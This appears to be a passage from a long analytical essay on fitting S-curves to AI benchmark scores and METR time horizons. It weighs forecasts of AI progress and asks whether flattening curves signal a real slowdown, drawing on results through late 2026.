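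The forecaster then fixes or estimates the floor, F, and the ceiling, L. F is usually the score expected from random guessing. Setting L to 100% assumes that every question is sound, while an audit that finds faulty questions may justify a lower figure. Estimating L from the scores avoids both assumptions but adds another unknown. A computer then finds the values that minimise the squared differences between the curve and the scores. From the fitted curve, the forecaster can read off the score at a future date, or the date at which the curve reaches a chosen score.

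To estimate the uncertainty, forecasters often redraw the sample of models at random thousands of times and refit the curve each time, much as METR does with its tasks. The middle 95% of the forecasts gives an interval that shows how much the result depends on which models happened to be in the data. It is usually too narrow because it leaves out the risk that the forecaster fixed the wrong ceiling, chose the wrong type of curve, or failed to foresee a new training method.

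A straight line through the percentages is easier to fit, but it eventually passes 100%. The best ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 3% in May 2025 to 95.8% in November 2026, or about 5.2 points a month. A line through those two scores reaches 127% in May 2027, while a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches 99.5%. Between about 20% and 80%, though, a logistic curve is nearly straight, so the two methods give similar forecasts over a few months in that range.

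### Why early scores can't reveal the ceiling

Suppose the floor is zero. Long before the inflection point, exp(−k(t − t₀)) is much larger than 1, so the 1 in the formula hardly matters and the score is approximately

L · exp(k(t − t₀)) = L · exp(−kt₀) · exp(kt)

Well before its inflection point, a logistic S-curve is nearly exponential. Early scores are therefore enough to estimate the growth rate k and the product L · exp(−kt₀), but not to separate the ceiling L from the inflection point t₀. A benchmark with twice the ceiling and an inflection point ln(2)/k later would have almost the same early scores.

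The table shows three curves that start with the same exponential growth, tripling every year from about 0.5%.

| Year | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 80% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 24.2% | 26.9% | 28.8% |
| 5 | 40.2% | 48.2% | 54.9% |
| 6 | 51.5% | 65.6% | 78.5% |
| 7 | 56.9% | 74.5% | 91.6% |

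The highest and lowest curves are less than one point apart in year 3 and almost 15 points apart in year 5. On a 500-question test, the standard error of a score near 11% is about 1.4 points, so nobody could tell in year 3 which curve the models were following.

Forecasting is even harder in practice because k is also unknown. If the curve with a 60% ceiling has a k of 1.17 a year instead of 1.10, it can stay within about 1.2 points of the curve with a 100% ceiling from year 0 to year 4, but by year 6 it is almost 25 points below it. Five annual scores, the last near 29%, would therefore leave the ceiling almost unknown.

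Scores become useful for estimating the ceiling once the annual gains start to shrink, which on a logistic curve happens after the score passes half the ceiling. Even then, the forecaster has to assume that scores will level off only once, because a benchmark with separate clusters of easy and hard questions can level off halfway and then climb again.

### Forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, was 6.9%. Jacob Steinhardt's research group had commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU by the end of June 2022. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions.

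The forecasters combined trends with judgment instead of fitting a single curve, but they had very little to extrapolate from. They expected MATH scores to rise by about 0.7 in log-odds, and the actual increase was 2.6. They also predicted a score just above 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time. A Google model reached that level three years early, with a result published on the day the 2022 forecasts closed.

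Extrapolating from that jump would have overestimated the following year's score. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, drawn through 6.9% and 50.3%, gives at least 93% for June 2023, but Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports an actual score of 69.6%. Much of the first year's gain came from a single model, and no one could tell from the two scores alone whether a similar gain would follow.

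Some forecasters did much better in the second round. Steinhardt listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and further training on mathematics, and estimated how much each could add. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of the resulting distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. Steinhardt missed one important source, the additional data that larger models would train on.

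In a separate tournament in 2022, generalist forecasters with strong records still underestimated progress. They initially put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at only 55%, which models passed a year early. A reader of Steinhardt's first post had suggested checking how fast scores rose on earlier benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, where models predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. We can't tell from one example how common such jumps are, but it is a good reason to forecast a wide range when scores are near the floor.

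### One-step and two-step forecasts for AI agents

In February 2025, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* took a more systematic approach, comparing six ways to predict the best score at a given time. Two were one-step methods, which fitted an S-curve directly to scores against either release date or training compute.

The other four methods first used a straight line to predict an intermediate measure of capability from the date or compute, then used an S-curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. One intermediate measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The other was PC-1, the single factor that best explains differences among models across many benchmarks. It accounts for about 80% of the variation.

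If Elo rises in a straight line over time, a two-step forecast is still an S-curve when plotted against the date. The two-step method can draw on more data, because far more models have an Elo rating than a score on a new agent benchmark. All the rated models can help in estimating the pace of progress, and the few with both numbers are used to estimate how Elo relates to the benchmark. The weakness is that this relationship may change. For example, a new training method could make models much better at programming without making users like their chat answers much more.

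Apollo Research backtested the methods by fitting them to older results and checking their predictions against newer ones. The test covered 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard for open models. The researchers chose to predict Elo from release date and then benchmark score from Elo, partly because of the backtest and partly because the data were easy to get. The leaderboard doesn't test agents, so success on it was only indirect evidence that the method would work for them.

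They then made forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from cybersecurity competitions. A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the starting code's performance and a score of 1 matches a human expert's, so an agent that beats the expert scores above 1. The researchers made separate forecasts for agents running in simple software and for agents that developers had tuned to get the best results.

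Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the end-of-2025 scores and the median predictions of 421 people who had answered a survey on the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the survey | Apollo Research's forecast for January 2026 | Survey median for the end of 2025 | Actual score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0%, or 71.7% with o3 | 87% (tuned agents) | 88% | 80.9% |
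| Cybench | 35% | 66% (tuned agents) | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60, or 0.61 with o3 | 0.73 (simple agents) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The curve was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. For simple agents, Apollo Research forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench. The record scores don't show whether these forecasts were right, because developers generally tune their agents before reporting a result. RE-Bench has the same problem, and its actual score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks, but that score is still far above the forecast of 0.73.

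The researchers had warned that almost all their data came from models that didn't reason at length before answering, and some of them thought the forecasts were too conservative. The forecasts were too conservative for Cybench and probably for RE-Bench. Survey respondents predicted the RE-Bench score much more accurately than the curve did, but their median forecasts for the other two benchmarks were within four points of the curve's and erred in the same directions.

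Several survey respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified because they expected a rapid rise through what they called the "steep part of the s-curve". The scenario *AI 2027* had also forecast too high a score, 85% by mid-2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the best score by then was 74.5%, up from 72% at the start. Being in the middle of an S-curve doesn't guarantee a fast rise over the next few months, because the curve describes the long-run trend, while actual scores come from a handful of releases.

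### When the benchmarks reached 90%

Apollo Research also forecast when tuned agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified. Its central estimate was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February 2026, slightly below the record at the end of 2025, so progress might have seemed to plateau. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 93.9% in April, about a month after the central estimate.

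Some of that accuracy was luck, because the score reached 90% on schedule without following a smooth curve. The log-odds of the best score rose by only about 0.5 from o3's 71.7% to the end of 2025, and then by 1.3 in the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

The ceiling was also in doubt. Epoch AI had considered a fault rate of 5% to 10% likely, and the models it had run had together solved 87% of the tasks. OpenAI's audit implied a ceiling of about 84%, ten points below Mythos Preview's score. A curve with that ceiling would have been reasonable, given the audit, but it would have ruled out Mythos Preview's score.

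This uncertainty also affects calculations based on benchmark scores. In the comments on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter converted SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons of 6 hours for Opus 4.6 and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview. Another commenter calculated that this meant the horizon was doubling every 24 days. The first commenter had never published the conversion method because, without a known saturation point, the horizons "could really be anything".

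Cybench scores were forecast to reach 90% in December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges the company ran, in every one of ten trials. Opus 4.6, released in February, also had a perfect score on them. Anthropic left out the other five challenges for technical reasons, and a model that solved only those 35 would score 87.5% on the full set. If Opus 4.6 could reliably solve one of the other five, Cybench scores reached 90% before the forecast interval began.

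AI scores on RE-Bench reached expert level by the end of 2025, a year before the forecast's central estimate of December 2026. The result fell within the 95% interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033. That width correctly reflected how little the researchers knew, but it would have made the forecast of little use to anyone planning a replacement for the benchmark.

### Logistic, Gompertz or straight line

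Even with a known ceiling, the type of curve affects the forecast. The main alternative to the logistic is the Gompertz curve, L · exp(−b · exp(−kt)), in which b sets the starting level. It is steepest at about 37% of its ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic, and then takes longer to approach the top. If both curves have a ceiling of 100% and the same slope at a score of 50%, the Gompertz curve takes about 23% longer to get from there to 95%. If the logistic forecast for that rise is two years, the Gompertz forecast is about five and a half months longer.

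Past scores often can't show whether the logistic or the Gompertz curve is right. Krakauer compared their fits using a statistic called AIC, on which lower is better. On GPQA Diamond, the logistic curve had an AIC of 16.7 and the Gompertz 16.8. On MMLU, the values were 25.9 and 26.1. Both results are practically ties. The Gompertz curve did better on HumanEval, at 34.7 against 35.8, but that difference is also weak evidence.

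Krakauer's finding that S-curves beat a straight line on three of the five benchmarks is also less secure than it looks. Each S-curve has four adjustable parameters and was fitted to at most ten scores. For small samples, statisticians often add a correction to AIC that penalises extra parameters more heavily. With this correction, the straight line beats the S-curve on all five benchmarks if the noise level counts as a parameter, as it usually does.

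AIC does not account for the fact that a percentage is bounded, so a forecaster can sensibly choose an S-curve even when a straight line has the better AIC.

The fitted ceilings are even less reliable. The one for HumanEval was 104%, which is impossible. For GPQA Diamond, the logistic curve fitted to Krakauer's data, which ended in 2025, levelled off at 92%. The top models on Vals AI's leaderboard have since scored about 95%. Differences in testing might explain part of the gap, but the fit probably put the ceiling too low.

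### Estimating a ceiling in a controlled experiment

Ceilings are easier to estimate when researchers control the training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They set aside 1,000 problems, tested the model on them every 100 training steps, and sampled 16 answers to each problem. Their curve is

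R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of compute. If B is 2, the model has made 80% of its total gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

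The researchers generally left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, because the fits were more stable without them. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.) In most of their larger experiments, they fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and checked it against the next 8,000. In the longest run, they fitted it up to 50,000 and continued to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the predictions. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for A.

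These forecasts were easier to make than forecasts of public benchmark scores because the model, the training method and the pool of problems stayed the same throughout each run, and the researchers could test as often as they liked. The researchers also only had to predict what would happen when compute doubled.

Even so, the training method set the ceiling, not the test. The researchers' best method for a model with 8 billion parameters had a ceiling of 0.61, and a larger model's ceiling was much higher on the same kind of problem. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Training on smaller batches of problems looked better at first but led to a lower ceiling, so a forecaster who judged methods by their early scores would have picked the wrong one.

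A record of the best public scores combines models with different sizes and training methods. Each model may have its own ceiling, but an S-curve fitted to the record has only one. This may be why fitted ceilings are so often wrong, since a new method can raise the limit that earlier models were approaching.

The type of curve can remain uncertain even in controlled training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of a model on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming. They fitted the first 200 steps with the S-curve above and with a line that rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Both fitted very well, with an average R² above 0.99, and were often nearly indistinguishable.

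The researchers then continued to step 350, bringing total compute to nearly twice the amount used for the fits. The mathematics run stayed closer to the line, but the mixed run levelled off, and the S-curve predicted its average score better. A forecaster at step 200 would have had no good way to tell which run would level off. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning tasks, and the average over many benchmarks was easier to predict than any single one.

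### What a fitted curve can forecast

An S-curve fit works best for forecasting when a benchmark already in its steep phase will reach a high score that is still safely below the ceiling. Suppose a benchmark's best score rises from 30% to 60% in a year. The table shows how many more months a logistic curve through both scores takes to reach 80% and 90% for different ceilings.

| Ceiling | Months to 80% | Months to 90% |
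|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 17 |
| 95% | 10 | 21 |
| 92% | 11 | 28 |

Uncertainty about the ceiling changes the date for 80% by about two months and the date for 90% by almost a year. If faulty questions put the ceiling at 89%, an honest solver would never reach 90%. A benchmark's designers could therefore use the 80% date to decide when to have a successor ready, without knowing how many of their questions are faulty. They should still allow for uneven progress. The *AI 2027* forecast for SWE-bench Verified also started from a score in the steep phase, and scores took at least six months longer than expected to reach 85%.

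The start of the rise is much harder to predict. In the spring of 2026, ARC-AGI-3 scores were all below 1%, with no upward trend to extend, yet the best model had passed 80% by December. Forecasts can still be accurate when scores start low. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, although the best score had been 2% before o3 raised it to 24%. But the survey stayed open for a time after o3's results came out, so some respondents probably knew that the rise had begun.

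The curve also can't show how capable models will be after they reach the top. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on Anthropic's Cybench subset, so any curve fitted to that benchmark would put them at the same level. But on CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities in real software, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview 83%.

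## Whether a flattening curve means AI progress is slowing

A benchmark's scores can flatten because the test can't measure further improvement or because the technology has reached a limit, and a single flattening curve can't show which. In the first case, newer models will still outscore older ones on harder questions, while in the second they will stop doing so on any test, however hard.

### Two mistakes in one argument

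In March 2026, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick published charts of four benchmarks with exponential curves drawn through the scores. He took them as evidence that AI was improving exponentially. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* (2026), a reply on Substack, objected that all four tests report percentages. One was GDPval, in which experts say whether they prefer a model's work to a professional's. Mollick's curve for it doubled every 237 days and would have passed 100% around April 21.

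The steep middle of an S-curve is easily mistaken for acceleration, as another of the charts shows. It covers a set of logic puzzles called Pencil Puzzle Bench, on which four models had scored below 10% over several years. Then Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 came out within about a month of each other and scored far higher, so Mollick's curve doubled roughly every quarter. But the scores of steadily improving models will also rise sharply once the models reach the difficulty of most of a test's questions. GPT-5.4 later made a smaller gain.

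Higher spending per puzzle may explain part of that jump. According to the reply, o3 cost $0.40 per puzzle, while GPT-5.2 cost $5.07 and GPT-5.4 cost $8.08, both at a very high effort setting. If the older models had been able to use ten times as much computing per puzzle, the rise might have been less abrupt.

The same reply also contained the opposite mistake. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, had climbed from about 12% to about 94% and were levelling off. A model that improved at a constant pace would produce the same chart, because a percentage has to level off as it nears 100%. But the reply described the chart, taken at face value, as evidence of "logistic, slowing improvement in AI".

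The reply considered that a ceiling might be responsible and used GDPval to check. The latest gain there was 12 points, to 83%, smaller than any earlier gain between successive models. But in log-odds, a rise from 71% to 83% is about 0.69, about the same as a rise from 50% to 67%. So at least some of the shrinkage came from the percentage scale.

### The case for a plateau

A flattening curve in METR's time horizons would be stronger evidence of a slowdown than flattening test scores, because task length has no maximum. METR reported that exponential growth fit the horizons closely, explaining 98% of the variation in their logarithms. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau fits the same data at least as well.

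They used METR's estimates for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve to the horizons in minutes:

horizon = γ / (1 + exp(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here d is the release date, γ is the upper limit, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. METR had said that the inflection point of such a curve would be far in the future. In Ge and colleagues' fit, it fell on June 6, 2025, eight months before they published.

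An S-curve like this reaches half its limit at the inflection point. METR's estimates for the record-setting models before and after that point were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, so the fitted curve must level off at about 200 minutes. That is a bold prediction, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already reached 173 minutes.

Ge and colleagues compared this curve with METR's exponential and with three versions of a model that has separate parts for base and reasoning abilities. The last column below is the square root of the error they reported.

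| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, both S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, both flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two parts, both exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve fits best by a wide margin, but the comparison favoured it because it was the only curve fitted by minimising squared errors in minutes. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair.

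Measuring errors in minutes also gives the early models almost no weight in the fit. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 20% is an error of 35 minutes. An S-curve that levels off near 200 minutes and passes close to that model would put the horizon of GPT-4, from March 2023, at well under a minute, compared with METR's estimate of 5.4 minutes. That error is large in relative terms but adds only about 2 to the mean squared error, so a curve can fit the 2025 models very closely even if it is badly wrong about those from 2023.

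On a logarithmic scale, the bend in 2025 mostly disappears. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, the record rose from 56 to 173 minutes, doubling about every 165 days, faster than the long-run pace of every 196 days. Growth did slow at the end of the data. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max implies a doubling time of more than 300 days, but that figure rests on only two uncertain estimates.

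### A product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a plateau, which a fitted curve alone can't supply. They suggest that scaling up data and model size drove the early growth until it became too expensive, and that training models to reason then kept growth going. Each technology follows its own S-curve, and the two multiply:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Ge and colleagues fitted METR's data with a base curve and a reasoning curve, which counts only for models trained to reason. The base curve had its inflection point on November 21, 2024, and the reasoning curve on June 6, 2026.

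Their theorem describes a simpler case, in which several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points multiply together. Each curve represents a technology that multiplies capability by a constant factor per unit of time while it is young and contributes almost no further growth once it has matured. Suppose two technologies have inflection points at times 6 and 12, and each multiplies capability by e (about 2.7) per unit of time while it is young. Capability at first grows about 7.4-fold per unit of time. Midway between the inflection points it grows about 2.7-fold, and by time 18 it hardly grows at all.

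Progress can thus look exponential for a long time and then stop, with no warning in the early data. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), which disagrees with Ge and colleagues about AI, gives the airspeed record as a historical example. The record rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, and the record still stands because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

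The theorem explains an eventual slowdown better than the recent acceleration. In the simplified case, all the technologies are present from the start and stop contributing one by one, so growth can only slow. METR's time horizons grew faster after 2024. The fitted model can reproduce that because its reasoning term switches on partway through, but the theorem doesn't cover technologies that start contributing later.

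Both versions also assume that growth will stop, which is what they are supposed to test. Every S-curve has a limit, so fitting one can estimate when growth will stop but not whether it will. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model has a built-in plateau unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they leave it to others to judge how likely that is. They list further weaknesses: they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, their two-part model has more parameters than METR's, nobody has validated the assumption that the technologies' effects multiply, and two components leave out much of what improves a model. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say their aim is to show how fragile the forecasts are.

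For the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the question in the original title became a more confident statement, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract keeps the same argument, including the claim that the inflection point has already passed and the disclaimer that the paper does not offer a rigorous forecast. It adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts and better academic discussion of them.

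### METR's reply

METR doesn't fit a logistic curve because it has seen no sign that the exponential growth is slowing, and because the left side of a logistic looks like an exponential. Small differences in the data can therefore produce very different estimates of the upper limit, as with the percentages in the previous section.

METR's point that early data can't locate a limit is a strong objection to the figure of 200 minutes, but it doesn't support the exponential, because the same data can't show that the limit is far away. Ge and colleagues similarly concede that the data alone can't rule out either alternative. The two sides differ mainly over what to assume for now, and over whether to look for a bend in minutes or in their logarithms.

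Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as "improving exponentially" and "hitting the wall" need a scale with equal units, which AI capability lacks. Lewis concludes that the gently rising line of the Epoch Capabilities Index and the steep curve of METR's time horizons show essentially the same progress on different scales.

This is a serious problem for claims that progress is slowing, but not for claims that it has stopped completely. If new models no longer beat their predecessors on any sound test with room for higher scores, stretching or squeezing the scale can't change that.

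### The models that came next

The single S-curve soon proved wrong. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its time horizon. The last column of the table compares each estimate with the limit of about 200 minutes.

| Model | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Multiple of the fitted limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 1.4 |
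| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 3.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about a working week | not reported | about 12 |

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in Ge and colleagues' data. METR added it to the chart on December 19, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. Claude Opus 4.5 alone doesn't refute the curve, because the interval around its estimate extends below 200 minutes. METR (2026) notes that the models' results are correlated, so comparisons between models are a little more precise than such intervals suggest.

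The estimate for Opus 4.6 is much stronger evidence, because even the lower end of its interval, 318 minutes, is well above the limit. However, it comes from METR's newer task suite, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, the largest increase for any model METR remeasured. Raising the limit by the same percentage would bring it to about 310 minutes, roughly the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 and less than half its central estimate.

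The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026. Its limit can be estimated roughly. According to Cotra, the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026, and therefore less than about 10 hours in early July. The reasoning curve reached its inflection point in June, so it could at most double after that. If the base curve had nearly finished growing, the product of the two curves would level off below about 20 hours.

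GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about 40 hours would be twice that. But this figure is second-hand, from Faisal, and depends on estimated human times, so it is weaker evidence against the two-part model than Opus 4.6's result is against the single curve. A model with a later reasoning curve, or with a third technology, could also fit the new data. The general idea of successive S-curves is therefore hard to refute, even if every particular version fails.

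METR's long-run exponential was also too low, though it came much closer than the plateau. It implied less than 20 hours by December, but the record had apparently reached about twice that by September.

### Plateaus predicted too soon

Alexander considers the S-curve fitted to METR's data the worst of three famous cases in which forecasters expected a trend to flatten and it didn't. In the other two, the United Nations repeatedly projected that declines in countries' birth rates would slow, but they continued at the same rate, and forecasters repeatedly predicted that solar installations would level off, but growth continued at the same rate every year.

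Alexander accepts that every exponential must end eventually, but he complains that forecasters tend to assume the bend comes at the time of their forecast. His three cases show that serious institutions can make this mistake for years, but not how often it happens, because he picked forecasts that were wrong. A fair count would also include plateaus that forecasters predicted correctly, such as a limit to ramjet speeds that an engineer could have calculated, and exponentials that people extended too far.

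He thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. For AI, that would mean modelling the growth of data centres and the pace at which researchers find better methods. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) makes a forecast of this kind. It calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizable share of computing spending. A company can quickly multiply its spending on a training method that uses 1% of its computers, but not on one that uses half of them.

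### How long an unexplained trend should last

For people who don't trust any such model, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process of unknown cause will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so in 2026 the rule predicts another seven years, with a 22% chance that the trend will end within two.

The 22% follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. After seven years, the trend can end within another two only if more than seven-ninths of its life is already over. The chance of arriving in the last two-ninths is 2/9, or 22%. In general, if a trend has lasted x years, then

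chance of ending within the next y years = y / (x + y)

Setting y equal to x gives 50%, so "about as long again" is the median rather than the mean. The mean is infinite because this formula allows for a few extremely long trends.

The result depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander also mentions 2017 as a possible start, which would lower the chance of an end within two years to 18%. But his rule uses the time since a trend last changed shape, and both METR's horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index seem to have sped up in 2024. If the present pace began in the spring of 2024, the rule would give a 50% chance, as of the spring of 2026, that it changes within two years, either by slowing down or by speeding up further.

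| What counts as the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress since 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| AI progress since 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| The faster pace since 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

The rule also gives no warning that a trend is about to end. For a trend that will last exactly ten years, it gives a median end of year 4 when applied in year 2, which is far too early, and year 16 when applied in year 8, which is far too late. After nine years it puts the chance of an end within the next year at only 10%, even though the trend will end then. The errors balance out over many trends viewed at random moments, but people ask about AI when progress has been spectacular or when a new model has disappointed them.

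Alexander limits the rule to "conditions of true ignorance" and doubts that the distribution behind it means much for AI. The rule works best as a check on overconfidence. Someone who is sure that progress will stop next year should be able to say what they know that justifies a probability above the rule's 12.5%.

### What a real slowdown would look like

A convincing case for a slowdown would start with tests on which the best models score well below the ceiling. For each test, the score first has to be adjusted for guessing and faulty questions:

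adjusted score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The log-odds of the adjusted score should then rise more and more slowly. Epoch AI uses similar transformations to look for an acceleration. It takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons and uses item response theory to combine several mathematics benchmarks into one measure with no upper limit.

Even after the adjustment, scores near the ceiling are too noisy to show whether progress is slowing. Suppose a model series gains 1.1 in log-odds one year and half that, 0.55, the next. The table shows how this slowdown would appear on a 500-question test with no faulty questions, for different starting scores. The last column is the difference between the two gains divided by its standard error, assuming the models' results are independent.

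| Starting point | Three annual scores | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the test | 25%, 50%, 63% | 2.4 |
| Near the top | 90%, 96%, 98% | 0.9 |

A halving in the middle of the range would just meet the usual standard of about two standard errors. Near the top, the same halving would be too small to distinguish from noise. Comparing the models question by question would help in both cases, but the test near its ceiling would still measure the difference less reliably.

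Judging whether progress is slowing requires several tests of different skills, because a single test can have a gap in difficulty between its questions or a long tail of very hard ones. On ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle-game benchmark, gains shrank in the autumn of 2026 even in log-odds. If gains had shrunk at the same time on tests of programming, science and office work that still had room for higher scores, a quirk in the questions would be an unlikely cause.

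Scores should also be compared at similar levels of reasoning effort and cost. On the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's scores at different reasoning settings were up to 2.1 apart in log-odds, almost twice the full-year gain in the example above. If a company released a cheaper model that reasoned less, the company's scores could stall while the technology kept improving. Rising budgets could also hide a real slowdown. This may be a weakness in METR's horizons, because METR checks that each model had a large enough budget to do its best, not that every model had the same budget.

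Scores for public models can also flatten because companies keep their best models to themselves. A curve based only on released models would then reflect what companies chose to release.

### The evidence in late 2026

Broad measures of checkable work show no sign of a slowdown. The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 11 points a year between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and by about 15 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Given the uncertainty in Fable 5's score, the second rate could be anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year, so this is weak evidence of an acceleration but fairly good evidence against a sharp slowdown. Time horizons were still growing about tenfold a year in November. The slower pace that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027 had not arrived.

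METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data that outsiders rarely see. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), scores on an index called AECI have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's broader conclusion that the pace has roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, but has no decisive evidence for this.

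Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone are compatible with one large jump, when Claude Mythos arrived, and no other change in pace, but he thinks adding the unreleased models rules that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data well. The two readings imply different forecasts, because a jump doesn't repeat every year, but neither includes a slowdown.

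Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz describes the published figures as only the part of the case METR was allowed to make, and thinks the full case is stronger. He may be right, but readers have to take it on trust. The index also covers only one company, so a speed-up there wouldn't show that AI as a whole was advancing faster.

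The best evidence on the other side comes from ordinary work. Naam reports that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete inside the company with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. This supports the view that forecasts based on tidy tasks exaggerate progress on messy ones. But growth slower than a forecast may still be as fast as it was a year earlier, so this isn't evidence of a slowdown. Four months of data from one company are too little to show whether growth has slowed.

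Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a test in which six models did real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. This is a single measurement, and calculating a rate of progress takes at least two, so the result doesn't show a plateau, though people could easily read it as one. Epoch AI could start to measure the rate by giving the same tasks to next year's models and scoring how close each comes to the standard, instead of only whether it passes.
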